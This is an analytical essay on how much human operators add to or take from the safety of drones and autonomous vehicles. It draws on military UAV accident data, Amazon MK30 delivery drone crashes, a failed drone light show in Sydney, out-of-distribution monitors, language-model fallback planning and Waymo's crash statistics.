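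The share of accidents attributed to human error is a poor measure of how well operators fly, because it also depends on how often the machinery fails. If engineers halve the number of engine failures, the human share goes up even though operators make no more mistakes. Nullmeyer's 83% may partly reflect better equipment. That can't be the whole explanation, since the magazine also reported that the Predator's mishap rate was rising, mostly because of human error.

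"Human error" also includes mistakes by people who would still be needed if the operators were removed. Of the Army's 69 cases, seven involved fuelling and ten involved maintenance. Another 13 involved poor planning or a crew that lost track of its surroundings, and in many of these the drone flew into a mountain in Afghanistan. Software with terrain height data might have prevented those crashes, whether or not it replaced the operator, but it would not have prevented the fuelling errors.

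### Landing by hand and landing automatically

The Shadow, which lands automatically, had a low share of human-factors accidents, but its landing system failed in six of its 24 accidents, or 25%. Pilots' landing errors figured in a similar share of accidents for the Hunter (22%) and the Pioneer (19%). Williams did not have the number of landings, which would show which method was safer.

The Predator had the highest human share, and its pilots landed it by hand. Yet only one of its eight human-factors accidents was a landing error, so hand landing does not explain the difference. Several other things might:

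- **Which accidents count.** The Air Force figures cover only the most serious accidents, normally those with at least $1 million of damage or a destroyed aircraft. The Army's list starts at $2,000.
- **Price and reliability.** A Predator cost $2.4 million and a Shadow $325,000. Makers of cheap drones save money on components and backup systems, so more of their accidents are mechanical and the human share falls.
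- **Controls.** Predator pilots had a joystick and pedals, while Shadow operators chose a height, heading and speed from menus.
- **Crews.** Qualified pilots flew the Predator. Enlisted soldiers with no flying experience operated the Shadow after a ten-week course.

Pagan, Astwood and Phillips (2014), in *Operator Qualification Differences between Manned and Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)*, cited Williams's figures as evidence that drones flown by qualified pilots have more human-factors mishaps. They suggested that habits from flying manned aircraft might be harmful when controlling a drone from the ground. That is possible, but 12 Predator accidents cannot separate the effect of the crew from the effects of price, controls and counting rules.

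The Army's later figures allow a slightly fairer comparison because they come from one service and account for flying time. Feltman and colleagues give rates of 1.28 accidents attributed to human error per 10,000 flight hours for the Hunter and 1.19 for the Shadow. The difference is tiny, but the Hunter's landing equipment may have changed since Williams described it. Two other Army aircraft types, both related to the Predator, had rates of 0.59 and 0.14, though the lower rate is based on only two accidents.

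Global Hawk is the most automated of the five, with everything from taxiing to landing programmed in advance. Williams had only three accident reports for it, too few for a meaningful percentage, but one shows how automation can move errors from flying the aircraft to planning the flight. The planning software set a speed of 155 knots between any two waypoints that differed enough in height. Its developers had descents in mind and did not expect two points on the taxiway to differ by that much. When the crew, unaware that the speed was in the plan, told the aircraft to taxi after a landing, it accelerated until it ran off the runway.

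In 2000 the Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, crashed in a similar way. Somebody had damaged its antennas on the ground, so the altimeter read two feet while the aircraft hovered at 500. When commanded to land, it descended two feet, and the software registered a landing and shut down the engine. Williams observes that the automation worked as designed in both cases.

An alert operator might have saved either aircraft, but only by noticing the false height or the absurd speed before giving the command. The Global Hawk's crew had no display that drew attention to the speed. The pilot of Helios, a very light high-altitude aircraft that broke up in turbulence in 2003, was worse off, because his control panel did not let him steady the aircraft by hand or recognise that it was about to go out of control. Operators who lack the right information or controls can still cause accidents but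 will rarely prevent them.

Sometimes an operator has to give up control to save the aircraft. In August 2021 the workstation controlling a Global Hawk locked up after 14 hours of flight. According to Marchbank's *The unseen hand*, the aircraft had a stored procedure for returning home by itself, but the pilot did not cut the radio link. It arrived too high, missed the runway and flew into the ground in North Dakota. Air Force investigators found that it would have made a normal approach if he had cut the link. The software's designers had foreseen the failure, but the pilot did not know when to let the software take over.

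### What a pilot loses on the ground

A remote operator has only what the sensors measure and the displays show, whereas a pilot in a cockpit can also feel the aircraft accelerate and shake, hear the engine's sound change, and turn to look around. Mitchell Bannink, an airline first officer who is also the University of Adelaide's chief remote pilot, told Marchbank that "you can't hear the rushing wind to tell you you're in a dive". Alan Hobbs, a human factors researcher who works with NASA, added that a remote pilot may not know the aircraft is in turbulence, heavy rain or hail, and cannot smell smoke.

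The view is narrow as well. Predator pilots took off and landed using a forward camera that covered 30 degrees. To look sideways, a remote pilot has to turn a camera or the whole aircraft, which takes time, and a satellite link adds more delay. According to *Situational Resource Management* (Royo and Anthony, 2014), an aircraft may take several seconds to respond to a command. That is too slow to correct for a gust, so the pilot has to send commands before they are needed. Royo and Anthony expect the ability to predict to matter more than quick reactions.

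These gaps probably lead to aircraft losses. Tvaryanas and Thompson analysed 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (2008). Feltman and colleagues report that errors in perceiving the surroundings accounted for 57% of the cases that involved human error. That figure does not distinguish between cues a pilot in a cockpit would have felt and cues anyone might have missed.

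Some of the missing information already exists on board. Accelerometers register the shaking, and a microphone could pick up engine noise. Designers more often compensate with automation, but Bannink points out that this makes operators rely on it more. Taking over from the autopilot was also slow on the Predator, because switching it off meant going through four menus, which took about seven seconds on average.

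Some of a pilot's bodily skills seem to matter less at a desk. Pagan and colleagues compared the knowledge, skills and personal qualities that experts had rated important for student naval pilots with those rated important for operators of naval drones. Of the 42 items on the operators' list, 38 were also on the pilots' list. Only the pilots' list included hand-eye coordination, depth perception, manual dexterity and precise use of the controls. The Navy team's explanation is that remote operators do not receive the sensations that prompt these skills, and that many of them fly by pointing and clicking.

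The items in the 90% overlap are mostly things like dependability, self-discipline and listening, which a good nurse also needs. The pilots' list also deliberately left out knowledge specific to aviation, because the Navy had drawn it up to select people before training. So the comparison cannot show how much of what a pilot learned in the air still works on the ground. It does suggest that the skills that go unused are the ones held in the body, which Collins calls somatic.

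It is also unclear whether operators need cockpit experience. Pagan and colleagues cite an experiment in which video game players did as well as or better than qualified pilots on simulated tasks that included landing a Predator. Landing in a simulator differs from handling an emergency. Still, if remote operators have tacit knowledge that saves aircraft, much of it is probably knowledge of screens, delays and how one particular drone behaves, and hours flown in a cockpit would be a poor measure of that.

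### Rescues that leave no record

The Altair, a relative of the Predator, provides one clear case of a rescue. During a test flight in 2004, the left-hand control console failed and the crew switched to the right-hand one, where a fuel switch was apparently in the wrong position, and the engine stopped. The pilot went through his checklist, restarted the engine and climbed back to the original height. Williams knew about this only because somebody told him; otherwise the flight would not appear in the literature on accidents. The case is also hard to score, because the handover caused the emergency and the pilot used a checklist to solve it.

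Holbrook and colleagues, the NASA team who studied airline crews, explain the problem with a story from the Second World War. Engineers plotted the bullet holes on aircraft that had returned from missions and planned to add armour where there were the most holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the other places instead, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Accident investigators have the reverse problem, since they study the aircraft that were lost and learn little about why the others returned.

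Existing methods of collecting safety data do not help much. On some airline flights, a trained observer watches the crew and notes threats and errors. If the crew does something well, the observer describes it in free text, which is hard to analyse. Air traffic services in Britain and Ireland use a survey that records good practice by controllers, but it covers only five kinds of behaviour.

Even so, the figures for airliners favour pilots heavily. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) works out how many times pilots step in for each accident that human error helps to cause. ALPA is a pilots' union, so it has an interest in the answer, but the arithmetic is easy to check:

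1. Between 2007 and 2016 the world's jets made about 629,000 successful flights for every accident.
2. At the 20% rate of malfunctions that NASA quotes, crews intervened 125,800 times per accident.
3. Dividing by 0.8, for the share of accidents that involve human error, gives roughly 157,000 interventions for each such accident.

As with NASA's own ratio, nobody knows how many of these interventions averted an accident, but if more than one in 157,000 did, pilots prevent more accidents than they contribute to. Airline crews very probably exceed that rate, and the Hudson landing is the best-known example of an accident averted this way.

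That conclusion applies to current airliners, which are designed to have two pilots handle whatever problems the software passes to them. An aircraft designed to fly without a pilot would handle many of the same malfunctions itself, so the fair comparison is between the crew and that software. There seems to be no equivalent of the 20% figure for drones, and it would be unwise to apply the airliner figure to them, because remote operators have less information and slower controls than airline pilots, and their aircraft break down in different ways.

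Rescues should be easier to estimate for drones than they were for airliners. An observer can sit in a ground station without taking up a seat on an aircraft, and drones transmit plenty of data that their owners can store. Holbrook and colleagues found signs of pilots' foresight in ordinary flight data. In one case, a crew reset the target speed early and so avoided being too fast at 1,000 feet. A drone company could find flights on which the operator overrode the software, then rerun each one in a simulator without the override. The number of reruns that crashed would be a first estimate of the rescues, as far as the simulator could reproduce whatever had worried the operator.

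### Coaching an automated search

Controlled experiments avoid the recording problem, because researchers can run the same task with and without the person's help. Cummings's claim that coaching improves automation by up to 50% comes from one such experiment. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues had each volunteer supervise three simulated aircraft and a boat as the vehicles searched for moving targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The vehicles divided the work among themselves and chose their own routes. Each volunteer could send them to search a particular area and accept, change or refuse the software's plans.

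The software offered a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session. For comparison, one person played an operator who accepted every plan and never suggested anywhere to search.

| Task | Result with coaching, compared with obedience |
|---|---|
| Finding targets | More than 20% better at every interval, and up to 50% better |
| Covering the area | Up to 30% better at the two shorter intervals, with no clear difference at 120 seconds |
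| Tracking targets | No measurable improvement |
| Destroying hostile targets | No difference |

People helped guess where targets might be but added nothing to the parts of the job that needed fast calculation. The vehicles planned their searches only four waypoints ahead, because the computation grows exponentially with distance. A volunteer could see a large unsearched area on the far side of the map and send a vehicle there. Faster computers or a better search method might remove some of that advantage, which depended partly on the planner's short horizon.

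The 50% figure also comes from a selected group. Thirty-one people took part, but only nine followed the instruction to work with the software and review its plans when prompted. The published comparison uses those nine, who changed the software's plan about 30% of the time on average and performed better than the other 22. A company that hired all 31 would not have got a 50% improvement. Cummings and colleagues mention earlier research in which operators who refused to cooperate made the whole system perform worse.

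The nine participants had about half an hour's training and no military experience, and played more video games than average. Their contribution therefore did not come from years of operating drones. The experiment also does not measure rescues, because the simulation assumed that no vehicle could be destroyed. It is good evidence that a person with a wider view can improve a search, but preventing a crash is a different task.

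### Adding up rescues and losses

The two sides of the record fit into a simple sum:

accidents avoided = surprises × chance of rescue − accidents operators cause

A "surprise" here is an event in which the software, left alone, would lose the aircraft. The numbers below are invented, because nobody has measured how often surprises occur or how often operators rescue the aircraft, for any drone. Suppose that a fleet meets 20 surprises a year, its operators rescue the aircraft in 40% of them, and the operators cause five accidents of their own. They prevent a net 20 × 0.4 − 5 = 3 accidents a year. If better automation then halves the number of surprises, the net figure becomes 10 × 0.4 − 5 = −1, so equally skilled operators now lose one more aircraft a year than they save.

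| Invented case | Surprises | Chance of rescue | Accidents operators cause | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present automation | 20 | 0.4 | 5 | 3 avoided |
| Half as many surprises | 10 | 0.4 | 5 | 1 added |
| Half as many, and software takes over the tasks operators get wrong | 10 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 avoided |
| Half as many, and better displays | 10 | 0.6 | 5 | 1 avoided |

With the original rescue rate and error rate, operators break even at 5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5 surprises a year. Better automation therefore makes operators less valuable even if none of their knowledge is built into it. But the last two rows show that a company can respond without removing them. Many of the errors in the accident records come from landing by hand, handovers and confusing menus, while the rescues people hope for come mostly from noticing that something is wrong. An operator who watches, and takes over only when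 he has a reason to, can still make many of those rescues while avoiding many of those errors.

The chance of rescue would probably not stay at 40%, either. Engineers will tend to automate responses to the easy surprises first, leaving operators with the hard ones, and people who seldom have to act may become less vigilant. But some problems that the software can't handle may be obvious to a person, such as an altimeter that reads two feet when the helicopter is at 500.

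The Army's figures give a rough idea of how many aircraft real operators would have to save to offset the accidents they cause. About 50 of its human-error accidents remain after excluding fuelling and maintenance errors. The rates that Feltman and colleagues give imply roughly 770,000 hours of flying over the five years. If software would have avoided all 50 accidents and caused none of its own, operators had to save one aircraft about every 15,000 hours to break even. They would need fewer rescues if the software also made mistakes, as the Shadow's landing system did. One rescue every 15,000 hours seems achievable for a crew, and it is rare enough that most operators could go years without making one.

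## How do autonomous aircraft cope with conditions nobody planned for?

A human operator can rescue an aircraft only when its software would otherwise lose it, so it is useful to know how such losses happen. Delivery drones provide the best civil evidence because they fly with nobody steering, over streets that change from day to day, and American investigators publish reports on some of their accidents.

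The best-documented delivery drone is Amazon's MK30, which weighs up to 82 pounds (37 kg). It rises vertically on six propellers, cruises like an aeroplane at about 67 mph, and hovers to drop its parcel from about 13 feet. It takes off, flies and lands autonomously, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025).

### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30 drones hit the same mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona, west of Phoenix. The NTSB's factual report, reproduced on the website NTSB Reports (2025), gives times that explain most of what went wrong.

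| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | A truck-mounted crane arrives at a building site |
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds nothing in the way |
| 7:30–8:00 | The crane's crew erects it |
| 9:47 | A drone leaves Amazon's delivery centre on a route planned at about 200 feet |
| 9:49 | The drone hits the crane's boom, 1.25 miles away |
| 9:58 | Another drone hits the same boom |
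| About midday | The ground crew's next scan is due |

On a calm, clear morning, the leading drone held its easterly heading until its data stopped about 150 feet short of the crane, roughly a second and a half away at cruising speed. Its flight track shows no sign that it tried to turn.

The heights are harder to reconcile. The crane's operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet and that the drones struck it at 150 to 165 feet, but one drone's last recorded height was about 200 feet. It may have dropped just before the impact, or its height reading or the operator's estimate may be wrong. The other drone descended from about 200 feet to 60 before contact was lost, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, but it is unclear whether it descended before or after the impact.

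Two scans a day are enough only if obstacles appear slowly. Anyone who saw a mobile crane parked at a building site at 6:58 could have guessed that it would be raised by mid-morning, though it is unclear whether Amazon's crew could see it from their roof. The crane's crew certainly knew, and could have passed this on by telephone. Collins calls this kind of knowledge relational tacit knowledge.

The loss of the trailing drone needs a different explanation. The leading drone took about 100 seconds to reach the crane. If the trailing drone took as long, it left about seven minutes after the leading drone's data had stopped. A rule that stops departures along a route when a drone disappears on it would have kept the trailing drone on the ground, even if nobody knew about the crane, and software could apply that rule.

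Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries on the Thursday and planned to resume them on the Friday, according to *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025). *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, from Particle.news, reports that the company's internal review found no fault in the drones or their systems. Amazon also added visual inspections for moving obstructions, so its remedy was to have more people looking, before the flight and from the ground. But the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association told the FAA that two crashes into one obstacle suggested "a systemic problem", according to FLYING.

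### Cables over back gardens

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's back garden. It then made what Amazon calls a *safe contingent landing*, in which the drone changes to vertical flight, scans its surroundings with its own sensors and picks a clear spot to land. The collision damaged the propellers but hurt nobody. The fallback worked, and supporters of designing around the pilot would cite results like this.

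A year later, on 20 November 2026, an MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, and hit a cable as it left. This time it did not land safely. According to the FAA's preliminary notice, cited in *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026), the drone struck a fibre-optic cable and a garage and became entangled in power lines. Kimmins (2026) writes in *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* that the cable had knocked off a propeller. The customer, Jim Brennan, was watching and realised before the collision that the drone was "going to come up under that wire."

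Brennan did not need a pilot's experience to predict the accident, because he could see the wire and knew the drone was about to go up. A remote operator might have predicted it too with a camera pointing upwards, if the picture was sharp enough to show a thin cable.

The FAA is still investigating, so it is not yet public whether the drone's sensors missed the cable or its software mishandled what they detected. The drone must have descended without hitting the cable, which suggests that it moved sideways while it was low. If so, programming it to leave by the path it arrived on would protect it from many unmapped cables. The drone could also stay above the wires and lower the parcel on a line, although the line could snag.

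Amazon had known about the danger since at least the Waco incident, so the condition was hardly new. FLYING reports that the company paid for the cable in Waco and apologised, but mentions no change to the drone.

Less is known about an MK30 that hit an apartment building in Richardson, near Dallas, in February 2026. Amazon said the drone was in vertical flight at the time, according to BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building*. The company was still looking for the cause when AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* (2026) was published.

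Some mistakes do no damage to the aircraft and will never reach an accident database. *Amazon Delivery Drone Drops Package Directly Into Customer's Swimming Pool* (Landymore, 2026) describes one from August 2026. The motion and navigation loops may have worked perfectly. The error was in the mission loop, where a person or system has to know that a swimming pool is not a suitable place to leave a parcel.

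### Shutting down the motors in mid-air

The MK30's test crashes in December 2024 had a different cause. One drone was returning to its landing pad at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet. Four minutes later, another did the same at 183 feet. Each drone measured its height with *lidar*, a sensor that times the reflections of laser pulses, and false lidar readings led the software to register a landing.

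The NTSB attributed the accident to an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", as worded on RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Accounts of the weather conflict. Bloomberg, which had reviewed NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made the lidar more easily confused by rain. FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. Amazon could have foreseen the conditions in either account. If it was raining, Amazon had failed to test the update adequately in one of the most common kinds of weather, and if it was dry, the update caused the fault in ordinary conditions.

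An earlier model, the MK27, had a lidar and two metal prongs underneath that moved when they touched the ground. The software registered a landing only if at least two of these three sensors detected one. Suppose that each sensor gives a false "landed" signal on one approach in 1,000, independently of the others. The chance of at least two false signals on the same approach is then about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. The true figure would be higher because mud might jam both prongs at once, but rain that causes a false lidar reading is unlikely to push in a metal prong.

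Amazon left the prong sensors off the MK30, and three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that they might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said that it had found ways to replicate the prongs and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models. It later changed the system to combine several sensor inputs, so that one bad lidar reading could not cause an accident. The FAA approved updates to the drone in March 2025.

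The Navy's Fire Scout helicopter had crashed in much the same way in 2000. Engineers at one company do not automatically learn from an accident at another, even when the report is public. Amazon would have benefited from having someone who remembered the Fire Scout crash in the design office, rather than at the controls.

### When the fallback meets another problem

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a test of the safe contingent landing that Amazon ran at Pendleton two months after the lidar crashes. Staff put a cart in the delivery area, and while the MK30 hovered above it, another employee flew a small drone overhead. The MK30 detected the drone, descended to get away from it, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unplanned takeoff, began to oscillate and crashed.

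Engineers would list both hazards, but the difficulty came from meeting them together, as with the gusts, rain and swinging load in the warehouse yard. One failed trial cannot give a success rate, and test ranges exist to find such failures before customers do. Still, the result is a reason not to judge how well an aircraft handles combinations of hazards by counting the hazards it can handle separately.

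A pilot with 215 hours on the MK30 was in charge of the test. The NTSB listed the pilot's control of the aircraft among its findings, although its account describes the MK30 making every movement itself. Anyone counting accidents by cause could therefore find this one under human error.

The largest recent failure happened in late May 2026, when many of about a thousand illuminated drones left formation during a Vivid Sydney festival show above Darling Harbour. Cove reports in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* that 89 drones were lost, six of which landed on boardwalks and a bridge. Nobody was hurt.

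The operator, SkyMagic, blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency". It said drones with an unreliable position had carried out their failsafe landings, according to a statement quoted in Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*. If that is right, the software assessed the drones' condition correctly, unlike the MK30's software in December 2024. A drone without a reliable position can neither hold its place in the formation nor find its way home, so landing at once was reasonable. However, landing straight down from that formation meant landing in the harbour (DroneXL, 2026).

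Positioning the fleet over water probably protected the crowd, since 83 of the 89 drones fell in. SkyMagic said that no drone had left the show's safety boundary, but a witness quoted in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* said that drones had come down within metres of people he was with. Both could be true if the boundary was too close to the public. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) has opened an investigation, and the festival replaced its remaining drone shows with fireworks.

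A 2023 drone show in Melbourne lost 427 of its 500 drones after the wind rose above their operating limit of about 8 metres per second. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau attributed the losses to strong winds and also found that the pilot was not fully aware of the wind affecting the drones. The operating limit already accounted for high wind, but a limit protects an aircraft only if a person or software compares it with the actual wind and acts on the result.

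### How long a person had to step in

The reports give rough times for several of these accidents. The fall times below come from *t* = √(2*h*/*g*), which ignores air resistance. Here *h* is the height and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity.

| Aircraft | Time available | What a person could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Leading drone, Arizona | Nearly two hours while the crane stood there, then about 1.5 seconds | Reported the crane and changed the route |
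| Trailing drone, Arizona | About nine minutes | Kept it on the ground or called it back |
| First test drone, Oregon | Less than four seconds | Almost nothing |
| Next test drone, Oregon | Four minutes | Delayed its landing while somebody looked into the crash |
| Shampoo drone, Michigan | The hover before the climb | Stopped it from climbing |
| Light-show drones, Sydney | Seconds, with dozens failing together | Moved the public back |

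A skilled pilot at the controls would have made little difference in most of these cases. The useful opportunities to intervene came before the flight or between losses, and they required someone who was watching the whole fleet and had the authority to stop it. That person would not need to be good at flying drones, but would need to be suspicious when one vanished.

The table also shows a weakness of fleets. A software update can improve every aircraft, but until somebody writes it, they all have the same fault. Two human pilots might both have failed to see the crane, but they would have been less likely to both stop their motors in mid-air, four minutes apart.

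These accidents are not a fair sample of how autonomous aircraft deal with surprises, because cases where the software coped are as hard to count as cases where an operator saved the aircraft.

### Accidents and flight totals

Judging how often drones crash also requires knowing how many deliveries they make. FLYING reported after the Waco accident that Zipline and Wing, two rival delivery companies, had together completed more than two million deliveries worldwide. Amazon had passed 100 deliveries in 2023 and had given no newer figure. In the accidents described here, five of its drones hit something in commercial service between October 2025 and November 2026. That would be one accident per 10,000 deliveries if Amazon had made 50,000, or one per million if it had made five million. Without Amazon's total, nobody outside the company can say which rate is closer, or whether its drones crash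 more often than its rivals'.

Two million deliveries are good evidence that ordinary flights go well, but they may not have included every rare condition. If a condition arises at random about once in a million deliveries, Zipline and Wing would on average have met it twice, and there is a 14% chance (*e*⁻²) that they have never met it. Amazon wants to make 500 million deliveries a year by 2030. At that scale the same condition would arise about 500 times a year, and if drones always failed in it, there would be more than one crash a day.

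### Detecting that something is unfamiliar

Software that has learned from examples will usually produce an answer even when the input resembles none of them. Engineers therefore add a separate monitor that only measures how unusual the input is. Researchers call this *out-of-distribution detection*.

In one common version, a neural network turns each training picture into a list of numbers, *z*, that describes its content. Engineers calculate the average of these lists, *μ*, and a matrix, Σ, that records how much the numbers normally vary and which of them vary together. In flight, the monitor scores each new picture:

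*d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

For a single measurement such as brightness, the score is the squared distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. If brightness averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, a reading of 150 is five standard deviations away and scores 25. When the score passes a threshold the engineers chose, the drone treats the scene as unfamiliar and changes its behaviour.

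Choosing the threshold is hard because the monitor makes so many checks. Suppose it checks once a second during a ten-minute flight and raises a false alarm on one check in 1,000. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%. A company whose drones turned back on nearly half their flights would soon raise the threshold, and the monitor would then miss more real surprises.

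Suppose engineers reduce false alarms to 1% of flights. If one flight in 10,000 meets conditions nobody planned for and the monitor always catches it, 10,000 flights produce about 100 false alarms and one real one. A human supervisor who receives those alerts will reasonably learn to expect each one to be false.

How unusual a picture is does not show how dangerous the situation is. A child's paper dragon on a lawn may score as very unusual and do no harm. A crane is a hazard, but in good light against a blue sky it may score low, particularly if the training pictures contained cranes. The lidar readings that caused Amazon's test drones to crash gave a height of zero for a drone that was 217 feet up. They probably looked entirely ordinary, since every normal landing ends with that reading.

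Comparing sensors with one another works better for that sort of fault. Investigators knew how high the drone was, so presumably some instrument had recorded the height correctly. A check could have kept the motors running while the air pressure or satellite position still indicated 217 feet. The Delft racing team used the same principle to deal with its overloaded accelerometer. Engineers can design such checks without examples of the strange event, but they have to know which quantities should agree.

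### Choosing what to do next

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the drone needs a safe response. Hovering gives it more time if it can determine its position and has enough charge. Climbing gets it away from people, but it may hit a cable. Returning home requires working navigation, and landing immediately requires a suitable site nearby.

Mejias and Roberts (2026), in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, divide an emergency landing into three tasks: understanding the surroundings, deciding which option carries the least risk, and getting the aircraft there. They argue that regulators and manufacturers concentrate on preventing failures and say far less about what an aircraft should do after one. An aircraft has no equivalent of the roadside, where a car can usually stop.

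The closest landing site is not always the safest. Suppose a drone with a weak motor is next to a car park, where landing has a 2% chance of hitting someone. It has a 90% chance of reaching an empty field further off, and if it fails on the way, a 30% chance of hitting someone on the road below. The field then carries a risk of 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, so the car park is safer. If the chance of reaching the field were 95%, its risk would fall to 1.5% and the field would be safer. A computer can easily compare these risks, but estimating how far a damaged drone can fly is hard because the damage makes the usual estimate unreliable.

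Engineers have begun to use language models, and vision-language models that also accept images, to judge scenes that no fixed rule covers. A program trained to look for flat, empty surfaces might choose to land on a school playground at 10:50 a.m. A language model has learned enough about schools to reject that site, because children may be about to come out. This is some of the social knowledge that Collins thought machines could not obtain, although the model gets it from text rather than from belonging to a community.

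Large language models are slow, so *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), by Sinha, Elhafsi, Agia and colleagues, pairs one with a faster monitor. The monitor compares a numerical summary of the current scene with summaries of ordinary ones. If the scene is unusual, the slower language model determines whether the anomaly matters and which fallback to use. Until it answers, the controller steers so that every fallback remains possible. In their tests, the monitor detected anomalies better than large GPT models that reasoned about each observation, even when the monitor used a much smaller model.

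In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), Ganai, Sinha, Agia and colleagues do the slow reasoning in advance. During normal operation, their system uses large models to suggest what could go wrong and where the robot could retreat. When the monitor raises an alarm, a fast planner plots a route to one of those places, avoiding areas it judges unsafe. This approach classified dangers more accurately than querying a slow reasoning model on the spot, and it made planning more successful in simulation and on a real quadcopter.

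Both designs plan ahead, as a good pilot does by keeping a landing field in mind before the engine fails. In both, the language model helps only after the monitor has detected something, or if the model happened to predict the right danger beforehand, and neither design would have helped a drone that had already switched off its motors.

### Why better reasoning may arrive too late

General AI progress has weakened one argument for keeping operators, because the claim that software cannot reason about a task it has never met is no longer plausible. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. According to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets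 Dumb* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

The difference between the two scores matters for drones too. Changing how the engineers connected the same model to the test raised its score by almost 30 percentage points. A drone's designers would have to make that connection themselves, through cameras, a flight controller and a list of permitted commands. The games also wait for the player to move and allow a lot of trial and error, whereas a drone keeps moving while its software runs, and a failed experiment may destroy it.

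The largest models run on racks of processors in data centres. An MK30 can lift a parcel of about five pounds, so it can carry only a much smaller computer running a much smaller model, which will probably reason less well. The drone could instead send pictures to a data centre over a radio link, but the link may be slow or missing in an emergency, especially one caused by interference.

The cost of delay is easy to estimate. A drone flying at speed *v* that takes *t* seconds to decide and then brakes at a rate *a* needs a distance of

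*vt* + *v*²/2*a*

to stop. At 30 metres per second, roughly the MK30's cruising speed, and with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the braking alone takes 90 metres. A reflex that takes a tenth of a second adds 3 metres. A language model that takes three seconds adds another 90. The leading drone in Arizona was about 46 metres from the crane when its data ended, too close to stop even with an instant decision, though a small climb might have taken it over the boom.

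Delay matters much less when a drone is hovering. In Huntington Woods, the drone could have hovered for three seconds while a model checked an upward photo for wires. The nine minutes between the crane impacts would have been plenty of time for a model on the ground to detect that a drone had disappeared and hold the next one.

Better models may help most before take-off, when there are no such limits on time, weight or radio contact. They could search building permits for cranes, look through thousands of normal flights for near misses, or invent awkward combinations of hazards for testers to try. Planners could then prepare for some conditions they had not imagined. The aircraft itself would still rely on quick, fairly simple responses, as the third view recommends.

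### Waymo and the difference between safe and adaptable

Driverless cars have much better statistics than delivery drones. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company did the analysis itself, but the difference is hard to dismiss over so many miles.

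In the same year, several Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Most drivers would have understood that the patrol cars were holding back traffic, even if they had never seen it done that way before.

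These facts are compatible because strange situations make up a tiny part of the mileage. If the human injury-crash rate is 1, Waymo's is 0.18. If one mile in 10,000 is strange, and the car crashes 100 times as often as a person would on those miles, they add only 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01 to its overall rate. The car could be far worse than people at handling surprises and still keep almost all of its 82% advantage. The one-in-10,000 and 100-times figures are invented, and the real cars may handle most surprises well, but the average crash rate doesn't show whether they do.

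Autonomous vehicles can also fail in conditions that people did anticipate. The NTSB opened an investigation into incidents involving Waymo cars and school buses in Austin, Texas, on 12 and 14 January 2026. Waymo had already notified regulators in December of a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles. A stopped school bus is an obvious hazard for a driverless car. Like the cables that Amazon's drones hit a year apart, these incidents show that identifying a condition, and even issuing a fix, does not guarantee that the software will handle it.

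A passenger or regulator choosing between a person and a machine should usually give more weight to the average injury rate, since it includes unusual miles as well as ordinary ones. The rate is less useful for deciding whether to keep a supervisor who can step in, because that depends on what happens in the few cases the software can't handle. A company could measure those cases directly by staging surprises its engineers had not seen beforehand, much as Amazon did with the cart and the small drone, and publishing how many its aircraft survived. None of the delivery companies seems to have done so.

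## What combat drones in Ukraine do without a pilot

The Russian and Ukrainian armies jam the radio links between each other's drones and pilots every day, a kind of surprise that delivery companies may not spring on their own drones. Jamming removes the pilot from the control loop whether or not the software is ready, whereas a civil operator leaves it when a company and a regulator decide that the software is ready.

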